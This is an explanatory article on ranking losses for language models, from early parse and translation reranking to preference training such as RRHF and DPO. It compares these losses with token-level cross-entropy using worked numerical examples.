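# Ranking losses for training generative models to prefer better outputs

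## What a ranking loss does and where it came from

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to lower it. A ranking loss compares several outputs of a generative model for the same input, such as several summaries of one news article, and is low when the model scores the better outputs above the worse ones. Researchers have trained language systems this way since about 2000, starting with parsers and translation systems and later moving to neural summarizers. Since 2023, they have also used ranking losses to train chat models, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences.

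### How one input comes to have many outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the input and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-text marker. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token output whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

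Multiplying hundreds of such numbers gives results too small to be convenient, so in practice one adds their logarithms. The sum is the sequence log-probability of the output y given the input x:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For the three-token output, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Each probability is at most 1, so each term is zero or negative, and every extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. A sum closer to zero means a more likely output.

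Nobody can compute this number for every possible output, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens. Decoding procedures therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step and extends only those. Sampling draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, which may be adjusted first. Either procedure can return several complete outputs for the same input. Each of these is called a candidate, to be compared with the others.

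Candidates from a single model can vary widely in quality. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) generated sets of candidate summaries for news articles with BART, then a standard pretrained model for summarization. They scored each candidate by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. The best candidates averaged 53.99 and the worst 33.48, while BART's ordinary output scored 44.88. Reliably picking the best candidate would therefore have raised the score by about nine points without changing the model.

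The ROUGE score here serves as a quality label, which is the number or rank that a metric, a reward model or a person gives a candidate. (A reward model is a separate model trained to score the quality of outputs.) The label adds information that BART's own probabilities mostly lacked. When Liu and colleagues compared better and worse candidate summaries, BART gave the better one the higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

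*Large Margin Neural Language Model* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this from speech recognition. The reference transcript of a *Wall Street Journal* sentence about a company contains the awkward phrase "plans for its defeat is confirmed", where a faulty machine transcript has "plans for a decade as concerns". Their language model, trained on a large collection of web pages, gave the faulty transcript a higher log-probability (−112.65) than the correct one (−116.52). The words "a decade as" occur 2,280 times in the training text, and "its defeat is" only 24 times. So the model had accurately learned which phrases are common, but its training had never compared a correct transcript with a faulty one.

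### The aim and the steps

Ranking losses supply that comparison by training the model to give a better candidate a higher score than a worse candidate for the same input. This score, called the model score, is computed from the model's own probabilities. The simplest choice is the sequence log-probability.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate several candidates for each training input, usually with the model that is to be trained.
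2. Label each candidate for quality.
3. Score each candidate with the model.
4. Apply the loss, which grows with the disagreement between the order of the scores and the order of the labels, and update the model to shrink it.
5. Check on fresh inputs whether the scores now follow quality, and also whether the model writes better text.

The first two steps can be done before training with the ranking loss begins. In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), a pretrained and fine-tuned model generates candidates for its own training set once, and is then trained further on those stored candidates with the ranking loss. This is much of the practical appeal, because generating text during training is slow.

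A small example gives the procedure some numbers. Suppose that a model has generated four candidates for one input, and that a metric has labeled them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Quality label | Length in tokens | Sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | −24.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | −10.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 12 | −15.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 8 | −6.4 |

The correct order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D.

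### Reranking and tuning before neural models

The idea began with parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins and Koo, 2005) developed a method that Collins had introduced five years earlier. An existing parser proposed candidate trees for each sentence and gave each tree a log-probability. A second model then reordered the candidates, using the parser's log-probability along with about 500,000 other features.

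Collins and Koo's main loss subtracted each rival tree's score from the best tree's score, then summed e^(−difference) over the rivals. Whenever a rival scores at least as high as the best tree, its term is 1 or more, so the total is at least the number of ranking mistakes, and lowering it limits how many mistakes there can be. The parser's accuracy (F-measure) rose from 88.2% to 89.75%, which removed about 13% of its errors. Collins and Koo also said the approach should work for machine translation and text generation.

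Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, had already applied reranking to translation, using lists of 1,000 candidates per sentence where the parsing work had averaged 27 trees. Unlike in parsing, a sentence has many acceptable translations, so it is often unclear which candidate is best, and a method that only separates the top candidate from the rest groups good translations with bad ones. They therefore trained on pairs of candidates at different ranks, with a loss that required a larger gap in score, or margin, between the better and the worse candidate near the top of the list. Mistakes near the top matter more because the system outputs only the first candidate.

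Reranking of this kind leaves the generator unchanged. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, applied the same reasoning to the generator's own settings. Statistical translation systems then scored each candidate by a weighted sum of features, and "tuning" meant finding good weights. The dominant method, minimum error rate training, could not handle more than a couple of dozen weights. Hopkins and May instead trained a classifier to pick the better candidate in a pair. In their example, the French "il ne va pas" has the candidates "he does not go", "he goes not" and "she not go", with quality scores of 0.42, 0.28 and 0.12. For each pair, they subtract one candidate's features from the other's, and an off-the-shelf classifier learns weights that predict from the difference which candidate is better.

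A thousand candidates make about half a million pairs per sentence, far too many to use, so they drew 5,000 pairs for each source sentence, discarded those whose quality scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the widest gaps. They reasoned that the system needs to put good translations above bad ones and gains little from sorting near-ties. The system then used the learned weights to generate the next round of candidates, for up to 30 rounds, so learning to rank changed its later translations. Across twelve combinations of system, language pair and feature set, the method did about as well as the established ones or better. It also ran without trouble on thousands of features, where minimum error rate training produced translations with quality scores near zero. Four years later, in *APRO*, Dreyer and Dong (2015) found an efficient way to use all the pairs instead of a sample,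 which made the result the same on every run.

### Margins over the beam

Neural translation models replaced these systems in the mid-2010s, and token-level cross-entropy became the standard loss. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, reintroduced comparisons between outputs by running beam search during training. At each step before the last, the loss penalized the model unless the correct partial output led the lowest-ranked partial output on the beam by a margin of 1. At the last step, the correct output had to lead the highest-ranked wrong one.

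On a small German-to-English task, translation quality rose from 24.03 to 26.36 BLEU with a beam of five (BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, much as ROUGE does for summaries). Training was slower, processing about a ninth as many tokens per second with the beam Wiseman and Rush used. The model learned nothing from a random start, so they had to train it with cross-entropy first. The later neural methods in this line also begin with ordinary training and do ranking after it.

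In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) computed their losses on finished outputs instead of partial ones, generally with 16 candidates per input. Two of their losses were margin losses that required the best candidate to score higher than the others by an amount that depended on how much worse the others were. They found that their sequence-level losses performed similarly to one another and, in a matched comparison, slightly better than the beam-search method. All of these margin losses single out one best candidate but don't constrain the order of the rest.

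The 2018 work by Huang and colleagues added that constraint after a simpler loss failed. The simpler loss raised the log-probability of correct sentences and lowered that of faulty ones. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, training could keep reducing the loss by driving the faulty sentences down, and the gap between correct and faulty sentences ended up centered on zero. A margin removes this incentive because a pair adds nothing more to the loss once the correct sentence leads by the required amount (again 1). They then built a second version that sorted the candidates by their number of word errors and applied the margin to every pair in the list.

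They used these models only to rescore the outputs of speech recognizers and a Chinese-to-English translation system. On *Wall Street Journal* recordings, the recognizer alone got 7.69% of words wrong, and rescoring with an ordinary language model lowered that to 6.59%. Training with a margin against the correct sentence lowered it to 5.56%, and the all-pairs version to 5.48%, so the extra comparisons helped very little there. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), worsened from 205 for the ordinary model to 564 and 348 for the two ranking models. This doesn't matter for a model that only chooses among other systems' outputs, but it would be a serious problem for one that has to write the text itself.

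### Summaries in 2022, human preferences from 2023

In 2022, Liu and colleagues applied the loss to such models. They trained BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained summarizer, to assign higher probabilities to candidate summaries with higher ROUGE scores, and kept cross-entropy in the loss to preserve the models' ability to write. The same year, Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to question answering and to generating text from structured data.

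Both methods still labeled candidates by their similarity to a reference, so they could not label a summary as better than the reference. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) said they switched to human preferences in *SLiC-HF* for this reason. They used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and left the rest of the method nearly unchanged. The comparisons were useful even though the summaries came from other models. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to dialogue in *RRHF*, using the first LLaMA models and ranking responses from several sources by a reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a pairwise loss that needs no separate reward model, appeared in the same year.

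## How ranking losses differ from token-level cross-entropy

Token-level cross-entropy, which is normally used before ranking, trains a model to reproduce reference outputs one token at a time. A ranking loss compares whole outputs but doesn't specify how much probability any of them should have.

### Cross-entropy and its one-point target

For an input x with a reference output y* of n tokens, token-level cross-entropy is

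L = −[log P(y*₁ | x) + log P(y*₂ | x, y*₁) + … + log P(y*ₙ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₙ₋₁)] = −log P(y* | x)

Token-level cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of a reference output, is the negative log-probability of the whole reference. A reference with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and the loss reaches zero only at probability 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on reference outputs with this loss.

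Token-level cross-entropy measures how badly the model's next-token distribution fits a target that gives probability 1 to the reference's next token and 0 to every other token. Over the whole sequence, the target gives probability 1 to the reference and 0 to every other output, which Liu and colleagues call a one-point distribution. Taken literally, this target is wrong for most writing tasks. A news article has many good summaries, but a model with zero loss would assign probability 0 to all of them except the reference, just as it would for gibberish.

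More references for each input would reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that the references' relative frequencies would teach the model how to divide its probability among them. Most datasets have only one reference per input. The model still spreads its probability across other outputs because it uses the same parameters for every input and output, so raising the probability of one reference also raises that of similar texts. But how the model ranks two outputs it has never seen is then a by-product of generalization. Even with unlimited references, it would learn how often people write an output rather than how good it is.

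### Whose text the model trains on

During cross-entropy training, the model predicts each reference token from the reference's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it has no reference, so it continues from the tokens it has already picked. If the fifth token is a mistake, the model must predict the sixth from a text unlike those it trained on.

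This mismatch is exposure bias, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces to a 2015 formulation by Bengio and colleagues. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. If every token had an independent 1% chance of making the output permanently wrong, only 37% of 100-token outputs would avoid such an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that real errors don't compound so uniformly. If they did, sampling several answers and taking the most common one would only produce more failures, but in practice it improves accuracy.

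*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in recent models, which do worse on tasks with many turns when their own earlier errors are in the context. Gemma 3 12B could continue for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

Mechanically, ranking losses also use teacher forcing. For example, *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) trains a language model to turn household instructions into goals for a robot's planner to carry out. It scores each candidate by feeding the candidate's tokens to the model and averaging their log-probabilities. Unlike in token-level cross-entropy, these tokens come from a generated output, including any errors. So if the candidates come from the model being trained, or a similar one, training covers the kind of text that the model will later have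 to continue. But a label for a whole candidate doesn't show which token went wrong.

### Why label smoothing gives no order

Label smoothing, a common change to the cross-entropy target, lowers the reference token's target from 1 to 1 − β and divides β equally among the other N − 1 tokens in the vocabulary. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of the others gets a target of 0.000002. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident in its one reference.

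Label smoothing leaves some target probability for tokens other than the reference token, but it doesn't rank them because each gets an equal share. If the reference reads "profits rose sharply", then "steeply" and "purple" have the same target probability in third position. Smoothing also applies only at positions along the reference. If two candidates depart from the reference at the third token, and one continues sensibly while the other falls into repetition, the loss contains no term for any later token in either candidate.

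Liu and colleagues applied label smoothing to whole outputs instead of tokens. In their target distribution, the reference has probability 1 − β and all other outputs share β, but the better of any two candidates must have the higher probability. Their ranking loss enforces this ordering.

### The gradient of a ranking loss

Let s₁, …, sₘ be the sequence log-probabilities of m candidates for one input, used here as the model scores. A ranking loss L is a function of these numbers and the quality labels. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters θ in the direction that lowers L, and by the chain rule that direction is

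−∇L = w₁ ∇log P(y₁ | x) + … + wₘ ∇log P(yₘ | x), where wᵢ = −∂L/∂sᵢ

Each ∇log P(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that increases candidate i's probability fastest, so a positive weight pushes that probability up and a negative weight pushes it down. Cross-entropy fits the same formula with a single output, the reference, whose weight is always 1.

In a ranking loss, better candidates have positive weights and worse ones negative weights, and the sizes depend on the current scores. For example, the pairwise logistic loss for a better candidate i and a worse candidate j is

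log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

In a gradient descent step on the pairwise logistic loss, the better candidate, with score sᵢ, gets a weight of σ(sⱼ − sᵢ), and the worse one, with score sⱼ, gets −σ(sⱼ − sᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. The value of σ(sⱼ − sᵢ) is near 1 when the model scores the worse candidate far above the better one, 0.5 when the scores tie, and near 0 when the better candidate is far ahead.

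With more than two candidates, the weights from all the pairs add up. The four candidates in the earlier example had log-probabilities of −24.0, −10.0, −15.6 and −6.4, in order of quality from A to D. Summing over their six pairs gives:

| Candidate | Score | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | −24.0 | +3.000 |
| B | −10.0 | −0.023 |
| C | −15.6 | −0.004 |
| D (worst) | −6.4 | −2.973 |

The update raises A and lowers D almost as strongly. B and C hardly move, because each gains about as much from its comparison with D as it loses from its comparison with A. A candidate in the middle of the list can have a positive or negative weight.

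The same formula shows where in the text the loss acts. Take the candidates "he does not go" and "he goes not". Both begin with "he", and in the gradient for this pair the two terms for "he" have opposite weights and cancel exactly. The update concerns only the tokens from the first difference onward. Under cross-entropy every token of the reference counts, including those that all the candidates share. (The cancellation is no longer exact if the model score divides by length, since the two candidates may then have different divisors.)

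### Order without level

The weights in the table add up to zero. They have to, because this loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant c to every score changes nothing:

(sᵢ + c) − (sⱼ + c) = sᵢ − sⱼ

The loss constrains the order of the candidates' scores and, to some extent, the gaps between them, but not their overall level. If training lowered all four scores by 100, to −124, −110, −115.6 and −106.4, the loss would be the same, although each candidate would be e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. That probability would move to outputs outside the list, which the loss does not constrain. Under cross-entropy, any fall in the reference's probability raises the loss.

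In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) maximize the correlation between the log-probabilities of several translations of each source sentence and their quality scores. This correlation doesn't change when all the log-probabilities shift by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive factor, so they add a cross-entropy term on the best translation to keep the model's probabilities anchored to good text. Most methods combine ranking and cross-entropy losses in some such way, and a later section compares the options.

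### One training step on three outputs

To compare the two losses, suppose a model can produce only three outputs for some input: the reference, with probability 0.5; a good alternative, with probability 0.2; and a bad alternative, with probability 0.3. The model computes these probabilities from three adjustable numbers, called logits, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For simplicity, assume training changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1.

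Cross-entropy raises the reference's logit by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and lowers each of the others by its own probability, 0.2 for the good alternative and 0.3 for the bad one. A pairwise logistic loss comparing the good alternative with the bad one starts from a score difference of log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41, which gives a weight of σ(0.41) = 0.6. It raises the good alternative's logit by 0.6, lowers the bad one's by 0.6, and does not change the reference's.

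| | Reference | Good alternative | Bad alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After cross-entropy | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| After pairwise logistic loss | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

After the cross-entropy step, the bad alternative is still more likely than the good one. It lost more probability only because it started with more, and the good alternative would have lost more if it had been more likely. Repeating the step narrows the gap but never reverses their order, because the correction shrinks along with the gap.

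The ranking step immediately reverses the order of the two alternatives, but it also lowers the reference's probability from 0.50 to 0.49. The reference's logit did not change, but the good alternative gained more probability than the bad one lost, and the three probabilities must add up to 1. A drop this small is harmless, but nothing in the loss prevents it from continuing over thousands of steps. Sometimes even the preferred outputs become less likely, a problem known as likelihood displacement.

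Real models have no separate logit for each output, so a training step on one pair of outputs also changes the probabilities of many others. Lei and Liang give an example in which the instruction was to wash dishes with a dishwasher and the model had produced three candidate goals: a complete one, one that left out the dish soap, and one that left out both the soap and the cup. Their average log-probabilities per token were −0.0143, −0.0173 and −0.0221 before the ranking stage, and −0.0139, −0.0173 and −0.0236 afterwards. The gap between the best and worst goals therefore widened from 0.0078 to 0.0097. The model had not trained on this instruction, so the change came from generalization. The loss also included a cross-entropy term to maintain the overall level of the log-probabilities. This is only one example, and the model already had the three goals in the right order before the ranking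 stage.

The main differences between the two losses are these:

| | Token-level cross-entropy | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One reference output per input | At least two candidates per input, with quality labels that order them |
| What it compares | The model's next-token probabilities with the reference's next token | The model scores of whole candidates for the same input |
| Text the model conditions on | The reference | Each candidate, including its errors |
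| Use of bad outputs | None | Lowers their scores relative to those of better candidates |
| What it leaves undetermined | The order of all outputs other than the reference | The level of the scores, and everything outside the candidate set |

### How closely probabilities follow quality

Cross-entropy doesn't train a model to order its outputs by quality, though the model might still learn to do so through generalization. BART ordered its news summaries with 54.80% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. Liu and colleagues measured 79.63% after ranking training.

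Both figures come from comparing the best candidate for each article with the worst, which should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Liu and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE over sets of 16 candidates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On each model's own candidates, the correlation averaged 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for the ranking-trained model. Ranking training improved the ordering considerably, but probability still tracked ROUGE only weakly across the full set of candidates.

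They also varied the width of the beam search. A wider beam tends to find more probable summaries, which should help if more probable summaries are also better. As the beam widened from 4 to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 score fell at every step, from 44.29 to 42.79, while the ranking-trained model's score rose slightly, from 47.78 to 48.23.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer an explanation for such damage. Suppose that one candidate is correct, that it leads all the wrong ones by Δ in true quality, and that the score adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The more wrong candidates there are, the luckier the luckiest of them will be. With n candidates in total, its score gets a bonus of roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the correct candidate gets none on average. Search should therefore help only while Δ exceeds the bonus, which puts the limit at

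n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is below three candidates when Δ equals σ and about 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ, so a modest improvement in the score allows a much wider search. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that only one candidate is correct.

Dalal and colleagues then ran beam search over reasoning steps on 5,975 questions, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the models scored steps by their own perplexity, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left Qwen2.5's accuracy at about 71%, while Llama 3.1's fell from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%. Standard errors at width 4 were as large as 3.4 points, so the two drops are less certain than they look. The contrast with a better score is clearer, because the same search raised all three models' accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when a separate reward model scored the steps.

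For newer models, how well probabilities identify correct answers depends heavily on whether one compares answers across questions or answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten get a score of 1. On the second, one is correct and all ten get a score of 0. If one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random from the whole pool, the correct one has the higher score 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But the score can't help choose between answers to the same question, because they all have the same score. A model's probabilities can therefore reflect which questions are easy without reflecting which answers are right, and a ranking loss addresses only which answers are right.

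Zhou and colleagues measured both in five open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of their measures averages the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position. This is close to a length-normalized sequence log-probability, but differs when the model writes a token other than the most likely one. On this measure, a correct answer outscored an incorrect answer to the same question 52.8% of the time, which is barely better than chance and about the same as BART's result in 2022. The figure ranged from 47.1% for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 66.7% for a smaller Gemma 4. The best two of their four measures reached 61.5%. One of these is the average gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Comparisons between questions gave higher figures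 for every model and every measure.

These models have had further training after cross-entropy, so their weak ordering can't be attributed to that loss alone. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, included base models, which have had little or none of that later training. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and correlated sequence probability with correctness. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlations centered on zero for Qwen3 base models and post-trained models alike, except on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where the average was positive. The correlation also tended to be higher on prompts that a model mostly answered correctly. Weighting each answer's vote by its probability often did worse than a plain majority vote.

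Low probability carries some information about whether an answer is correct. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) sampled 100 answers per problem from Qwen-2.5-3B and tried to separate right answers from wrong ones with a cutoff on log-probability. Accuracy rose quickly as the cutoff moved up to −2.5, stayed level until −1.0, and then fell. Very improbable answers were usually wrong, so a low cutoff removed mostly bad ones. A strict cutoff also rejects correct answers, so some fall at high cutoffs is expected, but the plateau suggests that above a certain point a higher probability was little evidence that an answer was correct.

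A larger model doesn't necessarily rank its outputs better. Wu and colleagues compared translation models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger ones generally translated better, but their probabilities agreed with expert ratings barely more closely. SFT on good translations improved this agreement only slightly. For English to German, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from about 0.515 to 0.54 as the training set grew from 400 to 2,000 examples.

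Wu and colleagues' experiments also nearly isolate the effect of comparing outputs. For about 2,000 English sentences, they collected 16 translations each into several languages and scored them with a quality-estimation model. They then trained an already strong translation model further in two ways. SFT on the best translation of each sentence lowered its average score on XCOMET, a separate learned metric of translation quality, by 0.2 points. Adding the correlation loss, which uses all 16 translations, raised the score by 2.7 points. Bilingual raters also favored the new model, scoring its translation higher in 106 of 200 English-to-Chinese cases and lower in 32. The training made beam search more effective too. Beforehand, a beam of five gave worse translations than having a quality-estimation model choose from ten samples. Afterwards, it did about as well as choosing from 100.

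## Generating candidates and ordering them by quality

A ranking loss gets all its information about quality from the candidates and their labels. If all the candidates for an input share a mistake, comparing them can't discourage it. If the labels rank candidates with a mistake above those without it, training will make the mistake more common.

### Decoding methods

Beam search returns candidates that are likely under the model, but they often differ by only a few words because the most probable partial outputs tend to be variants of one another. Diverse beam search produces more varied candidates by splitting the beam into groups. At each step, it selects tokens for one group at a time and penalizes the score of any token just selected for an earlier group. A larger penalty gives more varied candidates, but it also tends to make the later groups' text less likely under the model.

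Nucleus sampling draws each token at random, but only from the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9. The first three add up to 0.95, so the procedure discards the fourth and rescales the others to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. This keeps some variety and removes the many unlikely tokens that can derail an output.

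Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on four summarization datasets, using a PEGASUS model with about 500 million parameters. Training the model to rank beam-search candidates raised a combined ROUGE score by 3.70% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 3.51% for nucleus sampling and 3.26% for diverse beam search. Even the weakest method therefore achieved nearly 90% of the best gain. The best method varied by dataset. A model trained on candidates from one method also performed well when it generated its final summaries with another.

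They noted that systems with a separate reranker had tended to use more diverse candidates. This is probably because a reranker needs only one good output in the set, whereas a model that writes the text itself benefits most from comparisons between outputs it is likely to produce.

Other experiments disagree about which method is best. Edunov and colleagues found beam search better than sampling at every number of candidates they tried, in German-to-English translation. In dialogue, Yuan and colleagues got the better result from random sampling. Their model's average score from a reward model was −0.96 with sampled candidates and −1.03 with diverse beam search, where higher is better. Three runs with diverse beam search ranged from −1.05 to −1.01, so the difference is larger than the variation between those runs. A conversational prompt probably has many more reasonable replies than a sentence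 has translations, which would make variety more useful. (Most of these experiments use between 4 and 32 candidates per input, and the effect of longer lists depends on the loss.)

### Whose outputs to compare

The candidates can come from sources other than the model being trained. Yuan and colleagues tested several sources with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which gives two responses to each prompt and records which one people preferred. They started from Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and varied only the candidates. Before this training, Alpaca's responses had an average reward of −1.18.

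| Candidates for each prompt | Average reward of the candidates | Average reward of the best candidate | Reward of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's two responses | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four responses from Alpaca (diverse beam search) | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| All six | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Second round: the dataset's two and four from the trained model | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
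| Third round: the same, with four new responses | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Training on the dataset's responses alone made Alpaca worse, because it already wrote better responses than most of those in the dataset. Yuan and colleagues repeated this training with two other starting models, which had rewards of −1.89 and −1.46. Both also ended at −1.31, so in this setting the candidates determined the result regardless of the starting model.

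In the first three rows, the trained model's reward is within 0.07 of the best candidate's average. Yuan and colleagues therefore call their method a "best-of-n learner". Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. A model trained with their method gets about the same reward from a single output.

This effect comes partly from imitation, because the loss includes cross-entropy on the best candidate. The ranking term also contributes, since removing it in a run with ordinary beam-search candidates lowered the reward from −1.03 to −1.14.

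The description fits the later rounds less well. Between the first and third rounds, the best candidates' score rose by 0.30 and the model's by only 0.08, leaving the model 0.29 behind. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues scored just the first turn of each test response but the whole of each training response.

The same reward model labeled the candidates and graded the results, so human judgments are a useful check. In 100 comparisons between first-round and second-round responses, human raters preferred the second-round response 10 times, never preferred the first, and called the other 90 ties. This suggests that the second round produced slightly better responses.

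*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that better preferred responses consistently improved models trained with DPO, regardless of the quality of the rejected ones. Greater contrast between the two responses helped mainly because the preferred response also tended to be better. This suggests that effort is better spent on finding one very good candidate than on finding instructive bad ones.

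A preference dataset built from other models' outputs can be used to train any new model without further sampling or labeling, as *DCRM* (2025) points out. However, it may compare outputs that the new model would never generate.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that on-policy candidates, which come from the current model, worked better for mathematics and coding, while off-policy candidates, which come from other or earlier models, worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations. Mixing the two improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, by an average of 6.03% over DPO with either type alone.

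The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes how the developers of a family of Chinese models built preference pairs. They collected responses from their own models and a pool of others, then chose the preferred response from the highest-scoring ones. The rejected response always came from a TeleChat model. Each pair therefore trains the model toward the best available answers and away from mistakes that it or a closely related model makes.

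### Whether to include the reference

Edunov and colleagues found that adding the human-written reference to the candidates, to guarantee a good one, can destabilize training. The model learned to assign low probabilities to nearly every output while keeping the reference slightly ahead, which satisfies a loss that constrains the order of the probabilities, not their size. This ruined the candidates it generated later. Edunov and colleagues therefore left the reference out and treated the candidate with the highest BLEU score as the best output.

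Shen, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation*, trained two models in alternation on news summaries. A generator based on BART wrote candidates, and a separate ranker learned to pick the best candidate out of a set of poor ones. The ranker's scores then served as part of the reward for training the generator.

With the best generated candidate as the positive example, the generator scored 46.86 on ROUGE-1, and using the ranker to select among its outputs raised the score to 47.63. With the reference as the positive example, the generator scored only 45.64, and selecting with the ranker lowered the score to 44.20. Shen, Gong and colleagues say that using the reference caused the problem because the ranker could succeed in training by recognizing it, which doesn't help in choosing between two generated summaries.

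Human-written text can be a useful candidate when its rank depends on its quality. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, adding the dataset's two responses to Alpaca's own raised the reward from −1.08 to −1.02. The reward model scored the added responses like any other candidate, and on average it gave even the preferred ones a lower score (−1.24) than Alpaca's own output (−1.18). Always ranking human-written text first causes problems because a model can learn to recognize the source. Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the reference out of the candidate set.

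### When candidates go stale

As the model changes during training, it becomes less likely to generate the candidates stored beforehand, so comparing them reveals less about its current mistakes. Edunov and colleagues warn that a model might separate stored candidates perfectly after a single update, after which the loss would have nothing left to correct.

One translation experiment compared generating new candidates at every training step with reusing a fixed set. The loss minimized the candidates' average error, weighted by their probabilities. New candidates raised the model's score from 32.21 to 32.85 BLEU, while the fixed set raised it to 32.44. The fixed set therefore missed almost two-thirds of the gain, but training on it processed text 26 times as fast.

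Regenerating the candidates once per round is a compromise. Liu and colleagues used their ranking-trained summarizer to generate new candidates, then trained it again on them. This second round raised its ROUGE-1 score by 0.23, from 47.78 to 48.01, after the first round had raised it by 3.49. They tested the second-round model for significant improvement only over the original BART, not over the first-round model, so the extra gain is uncertain.

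Yuan and colleagues' rewards also rose less with each round, from −1.02 to −0.96 and then −0.94. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A reward model picked the preferred responses from the starting model's samples in the first round and from the newly trained model's samples in the second. Rewards rose again in the second round, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Ranking methods can also sample throughout training, which makes them a form of online reinforcement learning.

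### Where the order comes from

The labels that take the least computation measure word overlap with a reference, but they need some care when used on single outputs. BLEU, for example, multiplies the match rates for phrases of one to four words, so a sentence with no matching four-word phrase scores zero however good it is. Edunov and colleagues start the counts for longer phrases at one, which prevents many candidates from tying at zero.

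Word overlap also penalizes good paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues tried a label based on the model's own internal representations, the vectors that its decoder computes for each token as it processes a text. They compute it as follows:

1. Run the candidate and the reference through the fine-tuned model, each with the input, and record the vector for each token.
2. For each stretch of n tokens in the candidate, find the most similar stretch in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision, P.
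3. Do the same from the reference to the candidate, which gives the recall, R.
4. Combine them as 2PR/(P + R), and add up the results for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Ranking by this label improved the combined ROUGE score by 3.20%, almost as much as ranking by ROUGE itself (3.26%). Since ROUGE was also the test, this is a good result for a label that doesn't count matching words. With the fixed vector for each token, which ignores context, the gain fell to 1.64%. The label needs no extra model, and it lets researchers report ROUGE scores for a system that wasn't trained on ROUGE.

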